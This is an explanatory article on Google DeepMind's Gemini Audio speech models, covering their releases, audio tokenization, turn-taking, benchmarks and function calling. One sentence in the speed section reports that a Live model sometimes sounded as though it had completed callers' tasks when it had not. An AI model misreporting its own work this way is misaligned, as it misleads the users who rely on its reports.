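# Google DeepMind's Gemini Audio Models

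## The Gemini Audio family and how speech models work

Gemini Audio is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) models from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Each model takes in speech, produces it, or does both. Some hold spoken conversations. Others translate speech into another language while the speaker is still talking, transcribe speech, or read text aloud in a chosen voice. In *Live dialogue*, Google DeepMind calls them its "most advanced audio models".

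The Gemini Audio models belong to the wider Gemini series, Google's general-purpose models for text, images, sound and video. Most people use them through other products, such as the Gemini app, Google Search, Google Translate or Google Meet video calls. Developers can also pay to use them through Google's programming interfaces and build them into phone agents, dictation tools or dubbing software. Google's music generator Lyria and its video generator Veo also produce sound but are not part of the family. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of the short documents in which the company describes each model, lists Lyria and Veo in a separate group.

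### Members of the family

Google released nine Gemini Audio models between June and December 2026. TTS in the names stands for text-to-speech.

| Model | Released | Task | Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | June 9 | Live speech translation | Audio, text | Audio, text | Generally available by November 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | August 26 | Transcribing recordings | Audio, text | Text | Available |
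| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | August 26 | Transcribing speech as it arrives | Audio, text | Text | Available |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | September 15 | Spoken conversation in high volume | Audio, video, text | Audio | Generally available by November 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | September 15 | Spoken conversation about harder problems | Audio, video, text | Audio | Generally available by November 19 |
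| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | September | Voice design, two-speaker dialogue | Text | Audio | Available |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | September | Everyday speech generation | Text | Audio | Available |
| Gemini 4 Live | December 2 | Spoken conversation | Audio, video, text | Audio | Rolling out |
| Gemini 4 Live Translate | December 2 | Live speech translation | Audio | Audio | Rolling out |

The dates come mostly from Google's announcements. *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* (Melendo Casado and Leonhard, 2026) introduced the transcription model on August 26. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) followed on September 15, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) on December 2. The June date for 3.5 Live Translate comes from *Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate lands with 70-language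 real-time speech* (PPC Land, 2026). The two text-to-speech models share a model card with the 3.8 Live models, and Google last updated that card on September 24.

Version numbers don't reliably show which model is newer. Google released Gemini 3.5 Transcribe after Gemini 3.6 and 3.7, as Android Authority noted in *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026). Gemini 3.5 Transcribe replaced Chirp 3, an older Google speech recognizer.

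The November version of Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* recommended 3.8 Live for large numbers of cheap, routine conversations and Extended Thinking for multi-step problems, which that model works through while narrating its progress. Gemini 4 Live seems to take over both uses. By early December, Google DeepMind had a single entry for live conversation that covered both high-volume use and reasoning, and McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, reported that developers can adjust the model's thinking level, which controls how much it reasons. The change Google advertised most was speed, with replies starting 0.39 seconds after the user stops speaking.

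### Was there a launch in November 2026?

By November 10, DeepMind's page for the Gemini Audio family carried a line about "intuitive inputs, natural expressiveness, and the ability to take action", which could easily have led visitors that month to think Google had just launched the models.

Google DeepMind launched no new audio models in November. On November 19 it was offering three models for live speech, 3.8 Live, 3.8 Live Extended Thinking and 3.5 Live Translate, all released between June and September. On November 23 the newest audio card in its index of model cards was still the one from September 24. The only Gemini card with a November date described Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which Google lists apart from the audio models. Google had published or revised an audio card with each earlier round of releases in 2026, so it is unlikely to have released a new audio model in November without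 doing so. The next new models came on December 2.

Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* announced a public preview of the model for developers in June, a stage at which Google still expects to change a product. By November 19 the model was generally available, meaning Google considered it ready for ordinary commercial use.

The family name also predates November 2026. On November 6, 2025, the model menu on Google DeepMind's home page included Lyria, Veo and the image generator Imagen, but not Gemini Audio. The earliest dated trace of the name is from the following month. A "Gemini Audio" logo heads Xu and Sainath's announcement, *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*, and also illustrates Abdullahi's news report of December 16, 2025, *Google Rolls Out Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio for Natural Voice Interactions*. In 2026 Google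 also used "Audio" in the titles of its model cards. Google DeepMind's index lists one for Gemini 3.1 Flash Audio, last updated on April 15, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* (2026) followed in June, although it then covered only one model.

The evidence favors August 2026 over November as the month when Google presented the family as a set. The web address of the Android Authority article on 3.5 Transcribe contains the words "google introduces gemini audio", its summary calls the transcription model the start of a debut, and a note at the end explains that the editors had removed a reference to future models. Ouyang and Jaganathan's announcement came three weeks later. Google seems to have planned one introduction in several installments, though the company has not described it that way.

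### The line from Gemini 2.5

The Gemini Audio models descend from Gemini 2.5. At its developer conference in May 2025, Google announced in *Gemini 2.5* that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash would gain "native audio output". On June 3, Bapna and Sainath (2025), in *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5*, described previews that developers could try of spoken dialogue in 2.5 Flash and controllable text-to-speech in both models, each with more than 24 languages. These previews already had many of the later models' features. The dialogue model could whisper on request, call outside software during a conversation, respond to the user's tone, and stay silent when background speech was not meant for it. In December 2025, Xu and Sainath released an improved 2.5 Flash Native Audio for voice agents and a trial of live translation through headphones that covered more than 70 languages, as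 3.5 Live Translate later did. The next generation began on March 26, 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which accepted streams of audio, video or text and answered aloud. Google then released more specialized models for translation in June, transcription in August, and conversation and text-to-speech in September, and replaced the conversation and translation models in December.

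### One spoken question, two designs

Google describes these models as "native audio", meaning that they take in sound and produce sound without turning everything into text in between. An older design, called a cascade, chains together one model that recognizes speech, one that reasons in text and one that speaks.

A woman in the quiet car of a late train whispers to her phone, "Will I still make my connection?" The man next to her is on a call.

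In a cascade, the first component waits for a pause long enough to suggest that she has finished. A speech recognizer then converts the recording to text, ideally capturing her six words and none of the neighbor's. A language model, which works only with text, turns this into a function call, a structured request that makes outside software look something up or do something, here for the train's position and the departure time of her next train. A timetable service returns the data. The language model writes "Yes, you'll have four minutes in York," and a speech synthesizer reads that sentence out.

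The first step kept her six words but lost the whisper and any sign that she was worried. The synthesizer had even less information than the language model, so the phone answers at full volume in the quiet car. A plain transcript also loses the overlap between the two people talking, because it puts all the words in a single line. If the recognizer lets some of the neighbor's words through, it will place them before or after hers as if she had spoken them. If she adds "the one to Leeds" while the phone is replying, the system has to detect the interruption, stop the synthesizer, transcribe the new words and run the chain again.

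Mistakes also become harder to correct at later stages. If she had mentioned a time that could have been "six fifteen" or "six fifty", the recognizer would normally pass on only one of them. If it picked the wrong one, the language model would reason about the wrong train, even if its reasoning was sound.

A native audio model receives the same question as a stream of audio tokens, which each represent a short slice of sound and which it processes much as it does pieces of text. Those tokens include the whisper and strain in her voice, as well as the voice of the man beside her. The model can use all of this in its answer. It can treat his voice as background, and it can reply quietly because the same network determines both the words and the sound. The timetable service still needs a function call, so even a native audio model has to write some structured text in the middle of a conversation.

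Bapna and Sainath explained the design by saying that people convey meaning through tone, accent and sounds such as laughter as well as words. A model that receives this information can still misread it, as Thor Schaeff, who works on Google DeepMind's developer tools, showed in an April 2026 talk, *From Transcription to Live Music* (Schaeff, 2026). He recorded himself speaking several languages and had Gemini 3 Flash, a general model that accepts audio, produce a transcript with an emotion label for each passage. The model labelled his German happy, though earlier attempts had usually come out as angry, and his French apology neutral, though he was used to seeing it labelled sad. It also got his Japanese introduction wrong. These were different recordings of one man joking, so they don't measure the model's accuracy. They do show that a label such as "angry" is the model's guess about a speaker's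 delivery, and a developer who builds on that label is relying on a guess.

Cascades still have some advantages, which is why companies keep building them. The text between the stages records exactly what the language model received and what the synthesizer was given to read. A bank, for example, can store and search this text, or filter the answer before anyone hears it. Engineers can see which stage failed, replace the recognizer without changing the rest, and use the strongest available text model in the middle.

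A native audio model can also supply a transcript. Schaeff described Gemini 3.1 Flash Live as returning its audio replies together with their text. But that transcript is a second output that plays no part in the model's reasoning, so it is weaker evidence of how the model produced its reply. A transcript of the user's words could contain an error that had no effect on the reply, or be accurate but miss that the model was responding to the user's tone. Somebody investigating a complaint would therefore need the recording.

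In practice, the two designs differ less than their definitions suggest. Engineers can have a recognizer label its text with emotion or speaker, which restores some of what a plain transcript drops, but only for labels chosen in advance. They can also let the stages overlap, so that the synthesizer starts on the first sentence while the language model is still writing the second. Schaeff argued for native audio from the architecture alone and offered no measurements comparing the two designs.

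The Gemini Audio family includes both speech-to-speech models and models that handle one stage of a cascade. The Live and Live Translate models take in audio and produce audio. Transcribe and Transcribe Live produce only text, and the two TTS models turn text into speech. A developer could build a traditional cascaded voice agent entirely from Google models, using Transcribe Live to transcribe the user's speech, any of Google's text models to write the reply, and Flash TTS to speak it. Google has this use in mind, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) lists "low-latency conversational agents" among the uses for its transcription models.

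### How sound becomes tokens

A microphone delivers sound to a computer as a list of pressure measurements. Google's Live API, the programming interface that streams audio to and from the Live models, takes in 16,000 measurements a second and sends back 24,000, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. A ten-second question is therefore 160,000 numbers, while its transcript might be only 30 or 40 tokens. A language model that processed the raw measurements one at a time would use nearly all its computation on details too small to mean anything, so every practical system compresses the sound first.

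For listening alone, the compression can be fairly simple. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes how Google's smaller open models, which anyone can download, take in audio. The software measures the sound's energy in a set of frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them. An encoder, a neural network with 305 million adjustable numbers, processes the result in chunks of 40 milliseconds, so ten seconds of speech make 250 chunks. Two layers shorten the sequence, then twelve "Conformer" layers combine attention across the whole recording with processing of neighboring moments. The encoder outputs a series of vectors, lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside the vectors for words.

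Vectors like these suit models that take in audio but don't generate it, such as the Gemma 4 models, which answer in text. Generating speech is harder. A language model generates text by computing a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, picking one, and repeating. To generate sound the same way, it needs a fixed vocabulary of sounds and a way to turn the chosen entries back into a waveform.

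Google has not published how its speaking models do this, but other laboratories have described theirs in full. One of the best documented is Moshi, a conversational model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, described in *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré, Orsini and colleagues, 2024). Its vocabulary of sounds comes from a separate network named Mimi. Mimi is a codec (a combined coder and decoder) like MP3, but it learned its rules from recordings.

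Mimi cuts the incoming sound into frames of 80 milliseconds. At 24,000 measurements a second, a frame holds 1,920 numbers. The encoder reduces each frame to one vector, which Mimi then replaces with eight tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a codebook, a learned table of 2,048 standard vectors.

The first codebook mostly captures which speech sounds are present, because Kyutai's researchers trained it to imitate an existing network that is good at capturing phonetic content. The other seven capture the rest, including the speaker's voice, the pitch and the acoustics of the room, and they work as a chain of corrections. As a simplified example, suppose the vector is a single number, 7.3.

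1. The first table in the chain offers 0, 5 and 10. The nearest entry is 5, which leaves an error of 2.3.
2. The second table offers −2, 0 and 2. The nearest to 2.3 is 2, which leaves 0.3.
3. The third table offers −0.4, 0 and 0.4. The nearest to 0.3 is 0.4, which leaves −0.1.

The decoder has the same tables, so it needs only the three positions to compute 5 + 2 + 0.4 = 7.4. In general, if $z$ is the vector and $e_k$ the entry from table $k$, each table gets the remainder

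$$r_k = r_{k-1} - e_k, \qquad r_0 = z,$$

and the decoder rebuilds $z \approx e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n$. Engineers call this residual vector quantization. Its appeal is economy: a few small tables can describe an enormous number of different sounds, because every combination of entries gives a different sum.

Mimi produces 12.5 frames a second with eight tokens in each, or 100 tokens a second. Choosing one of 2,048 entries for each token takes 11 bits, so the whole stream needs 1,100 bits a second, compared with 384,000 for the uncompressed sound at 16 bits per measurement. Mimi discards most of what a recording contains and keeps, as far as its training allowed, what listeners notice. What it discards cannot be recovered, so the language model cannot respond to sounds that are missing from the tokens.

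### How tokens become speech

Moshi's language model has about 7 billion parameters and advances in steps of 80 milliseconds, one for each frame. Each step involves 17 tokens. Eight describe what the microphone picked up from the user, eight describe Moshi's own voice, and one is a piece of text. A large network processes the conversation so far, and a much smaller one then fills in the tokens for the current step one after another. Mimi's decoder turns the eight tokens for Moshi's voice back into 1,920 measurements, which the loudspeaker plays during the next step.

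Because the user's audio and Moshi's audio run in parallel, the model needs no rule about whose turn it is. A silent user still produces tokens, which encode silence, and during an interruption both streams contain speech. To teach the model this, Kyutai's researchers used 2,000 hours of telephone calls with each speaker on a separate channel, because ordinary recordings mix overlapping voices together.

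The single text token matters more than its share suggests. At each step, Moshi predicts the piece of text it is about to pronounce, if there is one, before it predicts the sound. Défossez and colleagues called this an "inner monologue" and found that it noticeably improved the spoken language. So a model can use text throughout and still fit the definition of native audio. It differs from a cascade in that the text accompanies the sound instead of replacing it.

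Moshi's delay is short, with a theoretical minimum of 160 milliseconds. It takes 80 milliseconds to collect a frame, and the finer sound tokens trail the phonetic ones by one more frame, which adds another 80. The measured delay was about 200 milliseconds.

Other designs give text a bigger role. In Qwen3-Omni, an open model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in 2025, a "Thinker" takes in sound, images and text and writes the answer as text. A "Talker" generates audio tokens for that answer while the Thinker is still writing, and a final network converts them to a waveform. This resembles the last two stages of a cascade, except that the Talker also has access to the Thinker's representation of the incoming sound. It can therefore adjust its delivery to that sound, and might answer a whisper quietly.

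### What Google has disclosed

Google's own documents give much less detail. Its most detailed statement about the 3.5 models is that it built them on Gemini 3 Pro, its large general model from November 2025. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro model card for the architecture, training data and hardware. That card describes a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, a network that sends each token through only a few of its many specialized parts, so a very large model can run with the computation of a smaller one. The model accepts text, images, audio and video.

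Gemini 3 Pro, however, outputs text, and its model card does not explain how the model's computations become audible speech. Google DeepMind mentions only "native audio capabilities as additional outputs of Gemini". No public account describes a codec, codebooks, or how many audio tokens the model generates per second of speech. Schaeff's description is consistent with this and hardly more detailed. He said the team builds dedicated audio models on top of Gemini 3 research.

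Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* puts the limit for a single request to that general model at about 8.4 hours of audio, or 1 million tokens, which is roughly 33 tokens per second. The 3.8 Live models and 3.5 Live Translate accept up to 128,000 tokens of input, and the two transcription models accept 96,000. Google has not confirmed that these models count audio at the same rate. If they do, 128,000 tokens would hold a little over an hour of continuous speech, and 96,000 would hold about 48 minutes.

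The card also gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff for the 3.5 models, 17 months before Live Translate came out. For a name or piece of slang that first appeared in early 2026, the model therefore has to rely on sound and context alone.

It is unclear how native the Live models are. Bapna and Sainath wrote that Gemini "reasons and generates speech natively in audio". That would be true of a model that works in sound throughout, but it could also be true of one with a running text stream, like Moshi, or one closer to Qwen3-Omni. Schaeff called Gemini 3.1 Flash Live "full duplex", a telephony term for a line that carries sound in both directions at once. Moshi gets that ability from its parallel streams, but a system can also get it from a separate detector that cuts the reply short when the user interrupts. A user might find the two hard to tell apart.

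## Live conversation: taking turns, thinking and watching video

The user of a text chatbot presses a key to end a turn, but a Live model has to detect the end of a turn from sound alone. People pause to breathe, think or look something up, and only some of those pauses end a turn.

According to Google's *Live API capabilities guide*, a detector, which developers can adjust or switch off, cuts incoming audio into turns before the 3.8 Live models and the older 3.1 Flash Live receive it. The "full duplex" conversation that Schaeff described therefore probably depends on this detector rather than on parallel streams like Moshi's. Google wrote the guide before it released Gemini 4 Live, which may work differently.

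### One exchange, step by step

The woman on the train asks again, "Will I still make my connection?" This time she is using an app that a developer built on 3.8 Live.

Her phone keeps a connection to Google's server open for the whole conversation and sends sound in small chunks, whether or not she is speaking. If she switches off the microphone for more than a second, the app should tell the server that the stream has stopped, so that the server processes any sound still in its buffer. Otherwise the end of her question could stay there while she waits for an answer.

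The server uses voice activity detection (VAD) to separate her speech from silence and noise. The detector needs a little speech before it can react, and by then her first syllable is over. The server therefore adds a short stretch of earlier audio, which Google calls prefix padding. With the padding set to zero, the model might receive the statement "I still make my connection" instead of her question.

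Next, the server has to detect that she has finished, which it does mainly by timing the silence. By default it waits about 800 milliseconds, and Google recommends between 500 and 800. At 100 or 200 milliseconds, the server treats a breath as the end of her turn. If she says "Will I still make my connection", breathes, and adds "the one to Leeds?", the model receives two fragments and may answer the first without the second. With a wait of two seconds or more, she can pause freely, but every reply feels slow.

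No single setting suits everyone, since someone reading out a booking reference pauses for longer than someone asking the time. The sample settings in Google's guide use a wait of 100 milliseconds, which the guide later gives as an example of a value that is too low. An app with those settings would tend to answer people before they had finished speaking.

An app can avoid some of the delay by running a second detector on the phone. When it detects that the user has stopped talking, the app signals the server, which answers without waiting any longer. The server's detector stays on as a backup. Developers can also turn off the server's detector, but they then lose the padding and the tolerance for pauses. Google advises them to make their own software wait for at least 500 milliseconds of silence.

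The model's reply arrives in chunks, and the phone starts playing the first ones before the rest arrive. The reply begins, "Yes, you'll have four minutes in York," and she interrupts, "No, the Leeds train." When the detector picks up her voice, the server cancels the rest of the reply, along with any function calls still waiting for a result, and notifies the app. The app then has to stop the loudspeaker and delete the audio it has stored for playback. If the developer forgot this step, the phone keeps playing the audio it has already received, even though she is speaking and the model has stopped.

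The interruption can also leave the conversation history slightly wrong. The server keeps the part of the reply it had already sent, which may be more than she heard, because audio can reach the phone faster than the phone plays it. If the platform number was in the last two seconds of audio, which the phone had stored but not yet played, the history still includes it and the model may respond as if she knows it.

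Some sounds shouldn't interrupt the model. A listener who says "mm-hmm" usually wants the speaker to continue, but a detector that reacts to any speech will end the reply. The model's own voice can also end it by leaking from the loudspeaker into the microphone.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has measured how well models handle some of these situations. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* sets out four tests. The model should stay silent when a speaker pauses mid-sentence, start talking when the speaker has finished, respond properly to an interruption, and carry on through a "yeah" or "mm-hmm". In early December, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gave these combined scores for Google's models:

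| Model | Turn-taking score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (September 2025 preview) | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio (December 2025 preview) | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, high thinking | 91.9% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high thinking | 94.5% |

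Google's models went from failing most of these tests to passing nearly all of them within a year. Gemini 4 Live did not improve on 3.8 Live, but their scores are close enough that the difference may not matter. A combined score can also hide a weakness, since a model that handled pauses perfectly but often stopped talking when the user said "mm-hmm" could still do well overall.

### Speech meant for someone else

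Voice activity detection can detect speech but not whom it is addressed to, so it can't distinguish a user talking to the model from a man in the next seat talking on the phone.

Google's proactive audio feature lets the model stay silent when what it hears isn't relevant. In the 2.5 version, according to Google Cloud, the model responded only to queries directed at the device. *Gemini Live API*, a guide from the voice software company LiveKit, lists the feature as unsupported on the 3.1 models and off by default elsewhere. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* includes it among the features of 3.8 Live, but developers still have to switch it on, according to Google's instructions.

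Google has said little about which cues the model uses. The guide mentions only relevance, which would not always be enough. If the man says into his phone, "What time do we get in?", his question is highly relevant to an assistant that has just looked up the timetable. A native audio model could also use the loudness and direction of a voice (as far as one microphone preserves them), or whether it differs from the voice that asked the first question. The model could also make the opposite mistake and ignore the user. If she mutters, "That's a bit tight, isn't it?", the model may take it for a remark to herself, and she won't know whether it is ignoring her or just slow.

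Even if the model correctly doesn't answer the man, his voice could still trigger the detector and cancel a reply to her, so the phone would stop in the middle of a sentence. A developer can make the detector less sensitive, but it might then miss her whisper.

Google DeepMind advertises that its models distinguish "between direct engagement and background chatter". The four turn-taking tests don't check this, because none involves a second person talking nearby.

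### Thinking while talking

Language models usually answer hard questions better if they first generate intermediate reasoning. Users can wait for this in a text chat, but on the phone a few seconds of silence is enough to make people ask whether anyone is there.

Developers using 3.1 Flash Live could set its thinking level to minimal, low, medium or high. Google made minimal the default to keep replies quick. When the model called outside software, it was silent until the result came back.

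The two 3.8 models reduce the silence in different ways. Gemini 3.8 Live uses what Google calls interleaved reasoning, which seems to mean that it alternates between reasoning and speaking. Developers cannot set its thinking level. Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking reasons in the background while the conversation continues and gives the user progress updates. Its thinking level can be low, medium or high.

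If the woman asked for the cheapest way to reach Leeds that night without taking a bus, 3.8 Live would normally answer right away. Extended Thinking might first say that it was checking the trains, then that the last direct one had left, before recommending a route. She would know that the phone was still working on her question, but she might act on an early remark that the model's later reasoning contradicted.

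The server normally signals when the model has completed its turn. With Extended Thinking, the model can finish a spoken turn, such as "I'm checking the trains", while it is still working on the answer, so the server also sends a separate status that is either in progress or idle. An app that closed the conversation when the spoken turn ended would miss the answer. Developers can also request written summaries of the model's reasoning.

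Independent results support Google's advice to use 3.8 Live by default and Extended Thinking for harder problems. On Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning, Extended Thinking at its high level answered 97.7% of questions correctly, compared with 91.7% for 3.8 Live.

Artificial Analysis also asks people to carry out the same everyday task, such as booking a dental check-up or ordering pizzas within a budget, with two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. In these calls, 3.8 Live completed 94.6% of the tasks that required an action, and Extended Thinking completed 86.0%. The ratings calculated from people's choices were 1,063 for 3.8 Live and 927 for Extended Thinking, which implies that people would choose 3.8 Live about seven times in ten. 3.8 Live is also cheaper and simpler, so it looks like the better model for work such as a dental receptionist's.

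Li (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep* that Google nonetheless chose the reasoning model for its own consumer products. People can ask about anything in Gemini Live, the spoken mode of the Gemini app, so Google has more reason to prepare for hard questions than a dentist does.

With Gemini 4 Live, developers choose a thinking level instead of a model.

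### How fast is Gemini 4 Live?

Until recently, better answers meant a longer wait. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reported Artificial Analysis' results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. At the high thinking level, the model answered 95.9% of the Big Bench Audio questions correctly and took an average of 2.98 seconds to produce its first audio. At the minimal level, it took 0.96 seconds but answered only 70.5% correctly.

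By early December, the figures for Google's models looked like this:

| Model | Thinking level | Time to first audio | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog | Off | 0.63 s | 68.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio Dialog | On | 3.87 s | 90.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Minimal | 0.96 s | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | High | 2.99 s | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Not adjustable | 1.18 s | 91.7% |
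| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | High | 1.35 s | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Live | High | 0.39 s | 98.3% |

The scores for 3.1 Flash Live are slightly higher than in March, probably because Artificial Analysis improved its automatic grading in May so that it recognized more correct answers in long replies.

More reasoning now adds much less delay than it used to. Moving from 3.8 Live to Extended Thinking adds 0.17 seconds and raises accuracy by six percentage points. Gemini 4 Live is faster and more accurate than every earlier model in the table.

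Google's claim, reported by McNeal, that the time to first audio is more than three times shorter than 3.8 Live's therefore matches the independent measurements, since 1.18 seconds divided by 0.39 is 3.03. Artificial Analysis measured the 0.39 seconds at the high reasoning level, so Google did not get the figure by turning the reasoning down.

Google's main accuracy claim for the model seems to come from the same level. That claim is a score of 79.6% on the second version of Tau Voice, a test built on simulated customer-service calls. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Live, at the high level, an overall index of 84.7, which is the plain average of four scores. Three of them are 98.3 for reasoning, 90.8 for completed tasks and about 70.2 for people's preferences, once its published formula has converted the rating. The fourth is the score for customer-service calls, which must be about

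$$4 \times 84.7 - 98.3 - 90.8 - 70.2 = 79.5.$$

With rounding, that fits Google's 79.6%. So the speed and both accuracy scores appear to describe the model at one setting.

Artificial Analysis lists no results for Gemini 4 Live at lower thinking levels, so nobody can yet plot its version of the curve that was steep for 3.1 Flash Live. Lower levels might be even faster, or only cheaper, and cost may now be the better reason to use them. Testing Gemini 4 Live at the high level cost Artificial Analysis about five times as much per hour of input audio as testing 3.8 Live.

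Artificial Analysis defines time to first audio as the average time a model takes to generate its first token of audio, so the 0.39 seconds may measure the time to "Let me work that out" rather than to the answer. Gemini 4 Live probably starts to speak while it is still reasoning, much as Extended Thinking does, because it's hard to believe that it finishes reasoning through a logic puzzle in 0.39 seconds. Artificial Analysis doesn't report how long the model takes to reach the answer, which is what matters to a caller who wants to know whether the bank has canceled her card.

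If the server waits 800 milliseconds to be sure that a user has finished, a reply can't begin after only 390. Either the test tells the model when each question ends, or Gemini 4 Live detects the end of a turn faster than the 3.8 models do by default. It's unclear from Artificial Analysis' definition which is the case. If the test skips the wait, a user of an app with the default setting would hear Gemini 4 Live after about 1.2 seconds and 3.8 Live after about 2.0, plus the time the sound takes to travel over the network. The newer model would still be faster, but by less than a factor of two.

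A faster start also doesn't guarantee a conversation that people like better. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that people generally preferred models with a shorter time to first audio. Google's models no longer fit that pattern well. In the December ratings, Gemini 4 Live had 949 points and the older, slower 3.8 Live had 1,063, which implies that people would choose 3.8 Live about two times in three. The high setting of 3.1 Flash Live also had 1,063, despite taking almost three seconds to start. Artificial Analysis publishes a rating once its margin of error is no more than 75 points either way, so some of the gap could be chance.

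People's preferences in short calls can also mislead them. When the August results came out, the minimal setting of 3.1 Flash Live was the most popular of all the models tested, but it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. In some conversations, it sounded as though it had done what the caller asked when it had not.

### Watching video

The Live models can also take in video from a camera or a shared screen, which the app sends as still images, at most one per second. A hand gesture can begin and end between two images without appearing in either. Audio is sent without such gaps, so a model may receive the sound of a glass breaking but no image of it falling.

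Developers can lower the resolution of the images so that each one uses fewer tokens, but small print may become unreadable. By default, Google limits sessions with video to two minutes and sessions with only sound to 15. Developers can extend both limits, and an app can help someone through a whole recipe only if its developer has done so.

With earlier Live models, video mostly gave context to a spoken question. For example, a user could point the phone at a boiler and ask what the red light meant. Gemini 4 Live adds proactive video, which McNeal listed among its new features for developers. According to a Chinese news brief, 钛媒体's *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩短至不到2秒*, the model can watch a camera or shared screen with the user's permission and speak up when the picture changes. The user could leave the phone pointed at the boiler, and the model would tell them when the light went out.

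Deciding when to comment on video is a harder form of the turn-taking problem. When someone asks a question aloud, it's at least clear that they want a reply. Video changes constantly, especially with a handheld camera, and almost none of the changes are worth mentioning. People will turn the feature off if the model comments too often, but if it comments too rarely, it may let a pan of milk burn while someone is relying on it to keep watch. Artificial Analysis' speech tests don't involve video, so they don't measure how often the model gets this right.

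In Search Live, the spoken mode of Google Search, Gemini 4 Live also generates simple visuals to go with its speech.

Blind and low-vision people perhaps have the most to gain from a model that describes what a camera sees. Google DeepMind has piloted this kind of help with Aira, a service that connects its blind and low-vision users to human interpreters through a phone's camera. The pilot used technology from Project Astra, Google DeepMind's research prototype of an assistant that can see and talk. One image a second is enough for reading a menu or finding a dropped key, but far too slow for crossing a road. A user who cannot see the road has no easy way to notice that the model's description is out of date.

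## Acting on spoken requests

A Live model produces only speech and text, so it can't change a flight booking by itself. When a caller asks for a change, the model writes a function call, and software under the developer's control carries it out. An airline can therefore run its own checks on the request before changing the ticket.

### From speech to a changed ticket

A man phones his airline from a taxi and says, "Can you move me to Friday morning? The booking's K7PD3M, name of Okafor."

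The developer has already given the model a list of functions it may call. Each entry has a name, a short description in ordinary language, and the function's arguments, which are the pieces of information the model has to fill in. This airline's list has functions for finding a booking, searching for flights and changing a flight. The model uses the descriptions to choose a function, so a vague description can lead it to the wrong one even when it has interpreted the caller's request correctly.

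Here it needs the booking first, so it outputs something like this:

```json
{
  "id": "call-1",
  "name": "find_booking",
  "args": {"booking_code": "K7PD3M", "surname": "Okafor"}
}
```

The airline's software looks up the booking and returns the details under the same `id`, so that the model can match the result to its request. The model then searches for Friday's flights, tells Mr. Okafor that there are departures at 7:40 and 9:15, and asks which he prefers. He picks the later one, and the model makes the call that changes his ticket:

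```json
{
  "id": "call-3",
  "name": "change_flight",
  "args": {"booking_code": "K7PD3M", "flight": "XY214", "date": "2026-12-11"}
}
```

He didn't mention a flight number or a date, so the model took the number from the search results and worked out the date from "Friday", which it can do only if it has the current date. When the software reports that the change has gone through, the model relays the confirmation to him.

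D sounds much like B over a phone line, so the model might pass K7PB3M to the lookup. The lookup will probably find no such booking, and the model can ask Mr. Okafor to repeat the code. If the code belongs to a stranger, the lookup will also fail because the surname won't match. But if `change_flight` were carelessly designed to accept a code without a surname, and the model skipped the lookup, it could change a stranger's flight and then tell Mr. Okafor that his own had been changed.

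Errors in dates are harder to detect, because almost any date is valid. If a caller asks for the thirteenth and the model mistakes it for the thirtieth, the database will accept the change. To catch the error, the model has to read the change back before making it, and the caller has to be paying attention.

### Calls that wait and calls that run in the background

A flight search can take ten seconds, which is a long silence on the phone. Developers can choose whether the model waits for the result. A blocking call stops the model from generating anything more until the result arrives. A non-blocking call, which Google also calls asynchronous, lets the model keep listening and talking in the meantime.

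Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API* recommends background calls for lookups and blocking calls for payments, bookings and anything else that is hard to reverse, because the model must not confirm an outcome before it knows the result. However, functions run in the background by default, and Google Cloud's main example contradicts the advice. A user asks for a flight, the ticket purchase runs in the background, and the model answers a question about the time in New York before announcing that the flight is booked. If the payment failed, a user who had already hung up would believe that he had a ticket.

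In the same example, the model tells the user, "I'm booking your ticket now, please wait," only because the app has sent it a text message telling it to repeat that sentence. Without reassurance, people tend to say "hello?", and the model may respond by repeating the function call. Google Cloud says the chance of a duplicate call is small and suggests that the app ignore a repeated call while the first is still running.

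If the caller speaks while a blocking call is running, Google's server cancels it, but the airline's system may have already carried out the request. Suppose Mr. Okafor says "hello?" two seconds into the change. The airline moves him to Friday, but the model never receives the result, so it tries again. The second request harmlessly puts him on the same flight, but it could also charge him the change fee again. The airline's software therefore has to be idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

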